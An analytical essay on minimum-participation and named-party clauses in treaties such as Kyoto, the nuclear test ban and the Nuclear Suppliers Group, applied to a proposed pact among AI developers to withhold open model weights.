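Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In both, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. The earlier example may help explain this result. If there were a hundred states instead of ten, four members would still be enough to make the treaty worthwhile for them, but it would achieve only 4 per cent of the possible gain instead of 40 per cent.

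A clause requiring all ten states to sign avoids this. A state that signs gains 6.5 if everyone else signs too and loses nothing if someone refuses, so signing can't leave it worse off than refusing.

If a treaty among ten states requires only four to join, there are 210 possible groups of four, and every state would rather be one of the six left outside. If the states decide publicly and in turn, the first six can refuse and leave the last four to join. If they decide at the same moment and can't agree on which four should join, the treaty is less likely to start. Apart from everyone refusing, the only stable outcome in which all ten behave alike is for each to sign with a probability of about 11 per cent, and the treaty then starts less than 2 per cent of the time.

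If a treaty requires every state to join, any one of them can block it. If ten states each independently have a 10 per cent chance of refusing, a treaty that needs all ten has a 65 per cent chance of failing. Requiring only nine cuts that to 26 per cent, and requiring eight cuts it to 7 per cent. *Flexible Integration* describes full, rigid cooperation as an extreme way of dealing with free-riding, and finds that rules on minimum and mandatory participation are generally better.

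### Who wants which number

States have to agree on the clause before they decide whether to sign, and some of them may already plan to stay out. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this in three stages: countries choose the minimum, decide whether to sign, and then decide how much to do. It finds that only some countries sign, but that all may accept the minimum, including those that don't intend to sign. In the example, a state that stays outside gains nothing if the treaty never starts and 7 if seven others join, so it has good reason to support a clause that makes the others' treaty possible.

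States disagree about how many members the clause should require because they expect different roles. A state with an equal chance of ending up in any position gains an average of 0.65 for each required member, or 2.6 for four members and 6.5 for all ten, so it should vote for ten. A state confident of staying outside should vote for nine, since it would then gain 9.

*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that when countries are unequal, full participation would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power may get a rule that lets it free-ride. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a worldwide survey of climate negotiators, found that small countries with little bargaining power preferred high membership requirements, which suggests that negotiators recognize this risk.

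Drafters may not need to know every country's costs precisely. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification level for a treaty on the greenhouse effect is reasonably robust to changes in circumstances. They also found that a larger number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects, whereas in Barrett's models without such a clause, prospects worsen as numbers grow. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring nine-tenths of the states gives each member 5.5. Among a hundred states, it would give each member 86.5 for the same cost, so a state would lose much more by blocking the treaty.

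### When the benefit comes all at once

Every extra member helps in the pollution treaty, but with open weights, one strong free model can cancel everyone else's restraint. Suppose the ten parties are developers that can all publish equally strong models. Withholding still costs each of them 3.5. States sign the access bargain only after all ten withhold, and then reward each developer with contracts worth 10.

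If nine developers withhold, the tenth gains 6.5 by withholding and nothing by publishing, so it withholds too. All ten can therefore withhold even without a clause, as in the assurance game. But each has to trust all the others, since a developer that withholds while another publishes loses 3.5 and gets nothing in return. A clause requiring all ten to join removes that risk, so a developer can sign even if it doesn't much trust the others.

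Among the polluting states, the clause therefore makes each member pivotal. Each developer is already pivotal, and the clause instead protects it from being the only one to withhold its weights.

Barrett reaches a similar result in a later article on climate treaties and approaching catastrophes. If countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can succeed because everyone loses if it fails. In his words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". But a developer that breaks a pact to withhold open weights may lose much less than its partners, since it keeps the users its free model attracts.

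Suppose those users are worth 8 to a developer that publishes alone. Without a clause, it would publish if the other nine withheld, because 8 is more than 6.5. With a clause requiring all ten to sign, the others would be free to publish too if it refused, so it would not have the market to itself. It would gain nothing by refusing, whereas it would gain 6.5 by signing.

If the clause required only nine developers to join, the tenth could refuse, publish its weights and gain 8, while the nine members would each lose 3.5. A low requirement therefore makes the pact on weights harmful to its members, whereas it only makes the pollution treaty less useful.

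A pact can require many members and still take effect without the developers it needs. If only three of the ten can publish strong models, the pact works only if those three join. A clause requiring any seven of the ten could be met by 120 different groups of seven, and 85 of them would leave out at least one of the three.

### What four treaties require

Many environmental treaties take effect once a set number of countries ratify them. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, needed 50. Other treaties also require that the ratifying countries account for a minimum share of the problem. Together, the two conditions prevent a treaty from taking effect with only a few large countries, or with many small ones but without the countries that cause most of the damage. The table lists the conditions in four treaties that use both: MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships; the Montreal Protocol,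 which protects the ozone layer; and the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement on climate change.

| Treaty | Parties required | Share required | Entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MARPOL (1973, revised 1978) | 15 states | 50% of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant ships | October 1983 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 | January 1989 |
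| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 | 55% of estimated world greenhouse gas emissions | November 2016 |

The number of countries that ratify a treaty can be a poor measure of its coverage. By 1976, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and they had less than 1 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. Governments kept the participation threshold but made joining easier with a 1978 protocol that gave states three extra years to apply the rules on liquid chemicals. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, also credit the treaty's technical standards for tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them.

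The Montreal Protocol took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. Its minimum-participation clause can't fully explain this timing, because the treaty's trade restrictions also gave states a reason to join.

Some treaties take effect only if every affected party joins. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) gives the example of the convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which needed all 13 parties to join. The nuclear test ban treaty instead requires a list of named states to join, and it has never entered into force.

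The Paris Agreement entered into force less than 11 months after it was adopted, but that speed is little evidence of how well a minimum-participation clause can overcome free-riding. Each country chooses its own emissions target, so joining may require little of it. In the ten-state game, by contrast, every member knows that it will have to give up 3.5.

### How Russia became pivotal

Under a share requirement, a party's power to block depends on its size. Let *W* be the combined share of all parties willing to join and *T* the share the treaty requires. A willing party with share *s* is pivotal if

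*s* > *W* − *T*

Kyoto's threshold, *T*, was 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions. The emissions table attached to the report of the Kyoto conference gave the United States 36.1 per cent of the total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and Australia 2.1. If every industrialised country had been willing to join, *W* − *T* would have been 45 points. No country's share was that large, so none could have blocked the treaty alone.

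In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. That changed the sums:

| Countries refusing | Share still available | Points to spare | Countries that could block alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 45 | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 | Russia, Japan, Germany |

All the countries other than the United States and Russia together had 46.5 per cent, so once the United States refused, the protocol could not start without Russia. Japan's share was just too small for it to block the protocol in the same way. Australia's refusal in June 2002 would have given both Japan and Germany that power, but they had just ratified.

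Iceland became the 55th party to the Kyoto Protocol in May 2002, which met the headcount condition, but the treaty took almost three more years to start. Russia's target let it emit as much as in 1990, which was easy to meet because its emissions had fallen sharply with its economy. But Russia could gain from delaying ratification. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November.

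One large party's refusal thus gave another bargaining power. The Paris Agreement reduced this danger by counting the whole world's emissions. On the UN's list, China accounted for about 20 per cent of emissions and the United States for about 18, so the other countries could in principle have reached the 55 per cent threshold without them.

Once a treaty starts, this power largely disappears. In the ten-state game, a member of a ten-member treaty is supposed to stay because leaving would end the treaty and it would lose 6.5. But under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless its own text says so. If the other nine remain bound, leaving raises the state's gain from 6.5 to 9. The Paris Agreement has stayed in force through two American withdrawals. Keeping members in therefore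 takes a separate rule from the entry clause that makes it safe to join.

### What a pact on open weights should count

Requiring a minimum number of developers to sign would be the simplest condition but the least reliable. If every developer ranked in the July 2026 table except Moonshot had signed, six of the seven (86 per cent) would have joined, but the lag would have stayed at 1.7 months. Requiring a minimum number of states has the same weakness, because a hundred governments could sign without bringing in any company able to publish a strong model.

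A share of downloads is an imperfect match for a share of emissions, though it may look like the closest one because it measures how widely people use each developer's models. Many popular models are small, and past popularity doesn't predict who will publish the next strong one. Kimi K3, for example, had no downloads until July 27.

Climate treaties can use figures from a past year because a country's emissions change fairly slowly. In three months of 2026, five developers led or shared the lead in the open-weight ranking, so a fixed base year would soon give most of the weight to the wrong companies.

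A threshold based on computing power would at least favour companies that can train strong models, but closed developers own or rent much of that power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Closed developers might therefore reach a 55 per cent threshold by themselves, by promising to keep withholding weights they already withhold.

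These measures all add up contributions, but the lag depends on the strongest model outside the pact. A better condition would start the pact once every non-member able to publish trails the closed frontier by more than *L\** months, the lag that states need. At the end of July, Moonshot would have been pivotal if *L\** were three months, and at least six companies would have been if it were six.

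The measurement date would matter a lot. In mid-June, just before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model trailed by about 3.9 months. A condition requiring published open-weight models to trail by at least three months would have been met even if no developer had signed, and Moonshot could have published K3 six weeks later without having joined.

Inspectors would therefore also need to know about unpublished models, or the pact would need a margin for the progress non-members might make before the next review. Any simple margin wide enough to cover K3's 14-point jump would also have brought in many developers who turned out not to matter.

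### Letting the players choose the threshold

The theory predicts that self-interested parties will choose the most efficient threshold and then join. McEvoy and colleagues tested this with 72 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of six. Each player started a round with 10 points and could give up all 10. In the basic version, doing so earned every player in the group 4.5 points. The players first voted on how many had to join before anyone gave up points. They then decided one by one whether to join, and everyone could see how many had already joined or refused.

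In half the groups, every contribution was useful. If all six joined, each player ended with 27 points instead of 10. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players then joined in 82 of those rounds. The groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum possible. In similar experiments where players did not choose a threshold, groups earned between 22 and 60.5 per cent.

In the other groups, contributions after the third added no benefit. The efficient choice was for three players to join and finish with 13.5 points each, while the other three finished with 23.5. A selfish player would accept this, since they would finish with only 10 points if the agreement failed. But the groups chose a threshold of three in only 59 of 120 rounds, and in 31 of those 59 too few players joined. Usually someone whose signature was needed refused to sign, giving up 3.5 points to stop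 others from gaining more. In 18 cases, the person who refused had voted for that threshold.

In another 31 rounds, these groups required all six players to join, and all six joined in 22. Each player then got the same 13.5 points as a member of a group of three, so half the contributions did nothing except prevent free-riding. In the other nine, nobody contributed. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. McEvoy and Stranlund (2020) later modeled players who block profitable agreements for this reason.

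Someone who refused might instead have been trying to make the others take a turn next time, since the same six people stayed together for all 20 rounds. The experiment was small, with only 12 groups across four versions. Some versions gave players unequal returns from the shared contributions, but this made little difference to the results.

For open weights, the experiment suggests that exempting weaker developers could discourage stronger ones from joining, even when the weaker developers' models don't affect the lag. If Moonshot and DeepSeek withheld their best models while Mistral published freely, Mistral could end up with the best free model in the world. Moonshot might then refuse to join, even if the pact would leave it better off than no pact. Shareholders may care less about fairness than the players did, but a company also has a practical reason to object, because the exempt rival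 could take its customers.

In experiments by McEvoy (2008), people provided less of a public good when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. They provided more when everyone had to join before the agreement could start.

### When nobody knows where the line is

A threshold can keep a group cooperating only if its members know roughly where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group's common pool, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

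In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. Buying 15 chips cost a student €6, which was worth paying to avoid losing €15 if the others also bought 15 each. In another version, the loss was uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20. In the remaining versions, the threshold was uncertain, at anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the loss was either fixed or uncertain. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

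| What the students didn't know | Average pledge per student | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more but bought about half as much, because uncertainty turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once the pool held 100 chips, each extra chip reduced the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. With the ordinary 5 cents added, a chip that cost €1 brought its buyer only 20 cents, though it brought the whole group €2. When the threshold was known, a student whose chips were needed to reach it could save €15 by buying them.

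Cooperation was fragile even when the threshold was known. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. A pact on open weights could fail the same way.

Later work makes the result less bleak. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups can still cooperate when uncertainty about a threshold is small, but that cooperation fails when the uncertainty is large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

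The lag that an access bargain needs is uncertain too. It depends on how much each state values access and how burdensome the limits are, and governments may not know either in advance. In July 2026, Moonshot's signature would have been enough if states needed a three-month lag, but if they needed six months, it would have achieved nothing without more signatures. Z.ai could then have added at most half a month by signing, so it would have had little reason to give up its users unless it expected several others to follow.

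Climate negotiators can only estimate the climate's threshold, but developers can ask governments what lag they need. Governments might exaggerate, since a longer lag would make access more valuable to them while developers bore the burden. A government could make its answer more credible by signing the access bargain in advance, with its obligations to begin as soon as the residual lag reached the length it had stated.

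## What happens if an agreement waits for a list of named parties?

An agreement that waits for a list of named parties can't take effect without the ones that matter, but any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, names 44 states that must ratify it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it has 179 parties but is still not in force, because nine of the 44 haven't ratified. A list of AI developers would give each company the same veto, and would also go out of date within months.

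### Why drafters name parties

States without nuclear weapons can by themselves meet a treaty's requirement for a set number of ratifications. Fiji was the first state to ratify the nuclear test ban, in October 1996. *Spotlight on the CTBT* (Johnson 1999) reports that 51 states had ratified it three years later. A clause requiring 50 ratifications, like the one in the UN climate convention, would have brought the treaty into force by then, even though Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states among the 51.

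An agreement that starts once a set number of developers sign would have the same fault, since everyone except Moonshot could have signed in July 2026 without lengthening the open-weight lag. If the agreement names Moonshot, it can't start until Moonshot signs.

### How 44 states got on the list

Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva disagreed about whose ratification to require. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, the United States would have accepted the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty plus a set number of others. China insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well, and Russia wouldn't join without China. Johnson adds that Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan wanted to require ratification by every country that might develop a nuclear weapon or the ability to test one, especially the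 five recognised powers and the three that China had named.

The drafters used a technical rule instead of listing those eight states. The rule appears in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an unofficial copy of the text. A state went on the list if it belonged to the conference on June 18, 1996, had formally taken part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. This produced the 44 names in the treaty's Annex 2. They are the eight targets, North Korea, and 35 states without nuclear weapons, such as Austria, Bangladesh and Peru. Each of those 35 has the same veto as the United States.

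The rule probably made the list look neutral, but India remained unconvinced. Frontline (1999), an Indian magazine, called the clause a product of "backroom manoeuvres" to capture countries such as India. *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that India considered the clause unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also objected that the nuclear powers hadn't accepted a deadline for disarmament. It refused to join a consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996.

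The list has held up in one respect, since it includes all nine of today's nuclear-armed states, even North Korea, which first tested a bomb ten years after the list was written.

### Nine missing ratifications

The 44 states now stand as follows, according to UNODA and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

| Status in 2026 | States on the list |
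| --- | --- |
| Ratified | 35, including Britain and France |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then revoked ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Of the four governments that Johnson identifies as insisting on the strict clause, only Britain now has a ratification in place. No state on the list has ratified since Indonesia did in February 2012. Tonga became the 179th party in July 2026, but it isn't on the list, so its ratification didn't bring the treaty any closer to entering into force.

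The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it the following year, then revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing America's failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group. If the treaty had been in force, a state leaving it would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

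Ratifying early is safe, but it achieves very little on its own. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need eight more states. Even if each of those eight had a 50 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance of all eight ratifying would be only 0.4 per cent.

The required states' decisions affect one another, which could help or hurt. Russia told a conference in 1999 that its decision would depend on progress on ratification elsewhere, especially in the other required states. Diplomats there doubted that Pakistan would sign before India. In 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that American ratification could spur others to follow, and criticised China and India for waiting. The holdouts may also see little to gain from completing the list, since their rivals have mostly stopped testing anyway.

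The list cannot be changed before the treaty takes effect, because parties can propose amendments only after entry into force. States that have ratified can hold conferences to speed up ratification, but Johnson notes that the negotiators had ruled out using these conferences to waive or weaken the requirement, or to punish a state that blocked entry into force. The first conference, in October 1999, gave willing governments a useful deadline, and 25 states ratified that year. But a September 2025 draft declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expressed regret at "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the required states.

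Under the shorter list that the United States preferred, six of the nine holdouts would have had no veto, but the treaty would still not be in force because the other three are China, Russia and the United States itself.

### What works without entry into force

The treaty requires a monitoring system to be ready on the day it starts, so in November 1996 its signatories set up an organisation, the CTBTO, to build one. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Floyd writes in *Less testing was a choice* that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected every test that North Korea declared.

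Testing has also almost stopped. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't fully explain this decline. According to Carlson (2019), a specialist in nuclear safeguards, Russia last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before substantive negotiations on the treaty began in 1994. France and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan, which had refused to sign, last tested in 1998.

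Carlson argues that signing the treaty already has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect, unless the state makes clear that it won't join. He accepts that this argument is disputed, especially for the United States, which never ratified the convention.

The moratorium on nuclear testing works like a set of conditional pledges. Russia has said it won't test as long as the United States doesn't, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Such a pledge depends on each side being able to tell whether the other has kept its word. In 2026, the United States accused China of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the monitoring data are inconclusive,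 and that inspectors can't visit the site because the treaty isn't in force. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

Developers could also start monitoring under a pact on open weights before the last company signs, by notifying a testing body before each major release. Informal restraint would be harder for them than it has been for governments, because a government that stops nuclear testing keeps the bombs it has, while a developer that withholds its best model loses users every month it waits.

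### Seven suppliers and no treaty

Governments that exported nuclear technology formed a group without waiting for a treaty. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings that began in London in 1975 among seven supplier countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

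France was essential because it was offering to sell plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. If the others had tightened their rules without France, their customers could have bought from France instead. But France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and an existing committee on nuclear exports was tied to that treaty. The London group invited France anyway, giving more weight to its ability to sell dangerous equipment than to its treaty record.

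The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no entry-into-force clause. Its members agreed on guidelines, published them in 1978, and applied them through their own export laws, so no parliament had to ratify them. By 2013 the group had grown to 48 members.

Bringing in every important supplier meant accepting weaker rules. France and West Germany resisted a requirement that customers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't adopt one until 1992. The group also couldn't control suppliers outside it, such as the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

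Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in a similar position to France in 1975, because they can publish strong models but never signed the Seoul commitments on AI safety. A pact open only to companies that had signed those commitments would leave them out. A small group of capable developers could start with common guidelines, as the nuclear suppliers did, and add members later. But outsiders could undermine this group more easily than they could the suppliers' group, because Khan had to find customers and ship equipment to each of them, while a single release of model weights reaches every country at once.

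### A list drawn up in mid-2025

A drafter whose agreement needs a six-month lag could take an obvious list of parties from the July 2026 ranking: "This agreement binds its signatories once Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, SpaceXAI, Meta and Xiaomi have signed." Xiaomi was a borderline case. By November, the drafter would already have had reason to add Mistral because of its Large 4 model.

An older list, such as one drafted on June 30, 2025, from the models that developers had published by then, would have been worse. The judgments in the third column are guesses.

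| Developer | Open-weight models by June 30, 2025 | On the list? | Position at the end of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | R1, updated in May | Yes | 4.9 to 5.4 months behind |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Yes | No model above 50 points in mid-July |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Probably | 4.9 months behind, weights withheld |
| Mistral | Several models | Probably | No model above 50 points in mid-July |
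| Z.ai | GLM-4 models | Possibly | 4.9 months behind |
| Moonshot | Smaller models only | Probably not | 1.7 months behind |
| Xiaomi | MiMo, with 7 billion parameters | Almost certainly not | At least 5.4 months behind |

Moonshot became a leading open-weight developer with Kimi K2, which it published on July 11, 2025. Someone who waited until the end of that month to draft the list would probably have included the company.

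If the first five companies in the table had signed and kept their word, Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The lag would have been 1.7 months, the same as with no pact. Mistral could have stopped the pact from starting, even though its models weren't strong enough to affect the lag.

A technical rule with a fixed date would have had the same weakness. A list of every company that had published a model with more than 100 billion parameters by June 30, 2025 would have included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, but not Moonshot or Xiaomi. Annex 2 has lasted because countries take many years to build nuclear programmes, whereas Moonshot went from outside this hypothetical list to the top of the open-weight ranking in about a year.

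### Mergers, spin-offs and new firms

Annex 2 lists Zaire, which changed its name to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997 and ratified under the new name in 2004. This caused no difficulty because it was still the same state. But companies can merge, split or close, and it may then be hard to tell which company has taken over a promise. For example, SpaceX signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, but it is unclear whether its signature covers xAI.

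An agreement that requires every company on its original list to sign could never take effect if one of them closed before signing. Drafters can prevent this by dropping from the list any company that no longer trains models, and by letting a buyer sign for a company it has taken over.

A member could deliberately evade the pact by spinning off its strongest model and the team that built it into a new company that has not signed, then letting that company publish the weights. The pact should therefore bind every company that a member controls and any company that receives a member's weights or training code.

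Researchers who leave a participating company are harder to cover. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in 2023, and former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. A pact can't stop researchers from changing jobs, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A pact might even encourage departures, because researchers who believe in open models could leave a company that stopped publishing them.

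New firms still need time, money and computing power. Thinking Machines published its first Inkling model about 17 months after it was founded, and that model wasn't strong enough to change the lag. If officials revise the list every few months, they should catch most start-ups before those firms can change the lag, though an established company with a large computing budget could move faster.

### Selling a signature

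A company whose signature is essential can ask to be paid for it. In the earlier example, each of ten developers gained 6.5 units if all ten withheld their weights, and nothing if the pact failed. Once nine have agreed to join, they stand to gain 58.5 units in total, so the tenth could demand almost that much. Each developer would therefore like to sign last, but if all of them wait, the pact never starts.

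Some requests for money are fair claims rather than blackmail. At the 1999 conference on the nuclear test ban treaty, Bangladesh said it had delayed ratifying because of the cost of the monitoring system, and argued that the countries whose weapons made the treaty necessary should pay. It ratified five months later. A developer that stands to lose many users may have an equally fair claim, but the other members can't easily check how much it expects to lose.

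### Making the list less rigid

Drafters can reduce the risk of a veto or an outdated list in several ways, but a remedy that works for one treaty may not help much with another.

| Remedy | Effect on the test ban | Effect on a pact on open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew the list by rule | Little, since all nuclear-armed states are already on it | Adds new leaders and drops companies that fall behind |
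| Require all but one or two | None, since nine are missing | Removes a single veto, but may excuse the strongest developer |
| Apply the agreement provisionally | Binds willing states now, but not the holdouts | Members lose users while outsiders publish |
| Let a conference waive the condition | Could start the treaty without the holdouts | Could start the pact without a developer it needs |
| Name states instead of firms | Already does so | Covers start-ups and spin-offs in those states |

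An independent body could renew the list by naming every developer whose best model trails the closed frontier by less than the lag that states need. It would have to count models that a developer had announced but not yet published. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, so even a quarterly review could easily have come too late. An announcement should therefore trigger an immediate review, though a company added to the list could still refuse to sign.

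An agreement that requires all but one or two of the named developers to join works only if those that stay out are weak. If the July list had allowed one absence and Moonshot had stayed out, the lag would have remained at 1.7 months. The drafters could let only developers far behind the frontier stay out, but such developers didn't need to be on the list. The exemption is most useful for a company that the drafters named in case it caught up.

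Under provisional application, willing parties follow an agreement before it formally starts. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The News International's *Towards non-proliferation* argues that the test-ban treaty doesn't rule out provisional application, which would make testing more politically damaging. Carlson considers applying the whole treaty, or only its basic ban on tests. Neither would bind a state that hadn't agreed, so inspectors still couldn't enter Lop Nur without China's consent. Developers could apply a pact's testing and notification rules early more easily than its ban on publishing, because they would lose fewer users.

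Russia and China wanted a strict clause in the test ban so that it couldn't take effect without the states they were worried about. A conference with the power to waive the clause could have removed that protection. For the same reason, Moonshot might not sign a pact if a majority could later decide to proceed without DeepSeek.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, avoids this problem. It was to take effect only after every state in the region had joined and outside powers had accepted certain duties, but each state could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty applied among them from the late 1960s. Brazil ratified in 1968 but wasn't bound until 1994, when it waived the conditions. An agreement among developers could likewise let each one decide whose absence it would accept.

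The AI list would be shortest if it named states instead of developers. China and the United States could cover all seven developers on the July list, along with any new firms that those developers' staff founded in either country. But both governments signed the nuclear test ban on the day it opened for signature, and neither has ratified it. An arrangement like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which each government applies shared guidelines under its own laws, would avoid waiting for a vote in the US Senate. The US government would still need legal power to stop a company from publishing weights.

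## How could firms and states write a conditional pledge?

A developer can safely promise to withhold its weights if the promise takes effect only once every other developer able to undermine the access bargain has made the same promise. The harder questions are who decides when that has happened, and what the developer may do if an outsider then publishes a strong model. AI companies have already tied some safety promises to their rivals' conduct, but each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. In the United States, a pact to withhold weights might break competition law.

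### A bonus for signing

In an assurance contract, people promise money for a shared project and pay only if enough others promise too. This protects them from paying for something that never gets built, but anyone who expects the project to fail has no reason to sign. To give such people a reason, *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes that the organiser pay signers a bonus if too few people sign.

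His example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has ten people who would each get $100 of benefit from a project that costs $800. The organiser asks each for $80. With a bonus of, say, $5, each person faces these results:

| One person's choice | The other nine sign | Someone else refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs | $20 | $5 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 |

Without the bonus, someone who expects the pledge to fail would get nothing whether or not they signed. With it, signing is better whatever the others do, and if everybody therefore signs, the organiser pays no bonus. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas found in a 2017 experiment that these contracts increase the supply of public goods. Tabarrok has since worked on such experiments with both of them and reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses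 work. However, Tabarrok invented these contracts, and no participant in the laboratory experiments had a frontier model to give up.

Governments that want an access bargain could act as the organiser. In the earlier example, each of ten developers gained 6.5 units from a pact that needed all ten, and nothing if it failed. A bonus of 1 unit, paid to each signer if the pact failed, would give a developer a reason to sign even if it expected someone to refuse. But if one developer refused, the governments would owe the other nine a total of 9 units and have no pact. A developer that did not intend to withhold its weights might also sign just to collect the bonus, expecting the pact to fail. If all the others signed too, the pact would start with a reluctant member.

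In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let people set their own conditions instead. Each person chooses a number *k* and offers to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total. Suppose an organiser then picks the largest group whose conditions all hold. In the ten-state pollution treaty, a state lost 3.5 by joining and every state gained 1 from each member's cut, so a state that chose a *k* of four or more couldn't make a net loss.

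If four states have joined, the six outsiders gain 4 each. Each outsider can safely offer to join if all ten do, because nothing changes until the sixth makes the offer. Then all ten join, and the six gain 6.5 each instead of 4, while the first four gain 6.5 each instead of 0.5. Reischmann and Oechssler prove more generally that if people keep adjusting their offers and never risk a loss, they can settle only on an outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

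Free-riding is still possible. If seven states have joined, the three outsiders gain 7 each but would gain only 6.5 each if everyone joined, so they have no reason to join. In a pact on open weights, those three could be the strongest developers, which is another reason to base the condition on the open-weight lag.

### 222 votes out of 270

American states have used a conditional promise to try to change how the country elects its president. Most states give all their Electoral College votes to the candidate who wins in that state. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes.

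States have been joining the compact since 2007. Lopez (2026) reports in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become* that Virginia's governor signed the state's bill in April. By late November 2026, 18 states and the District of Columbia had joined, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. Together they hold 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the number needed for the compact to take effect. They lose little by waiting, because until then they award their votes in the old way.

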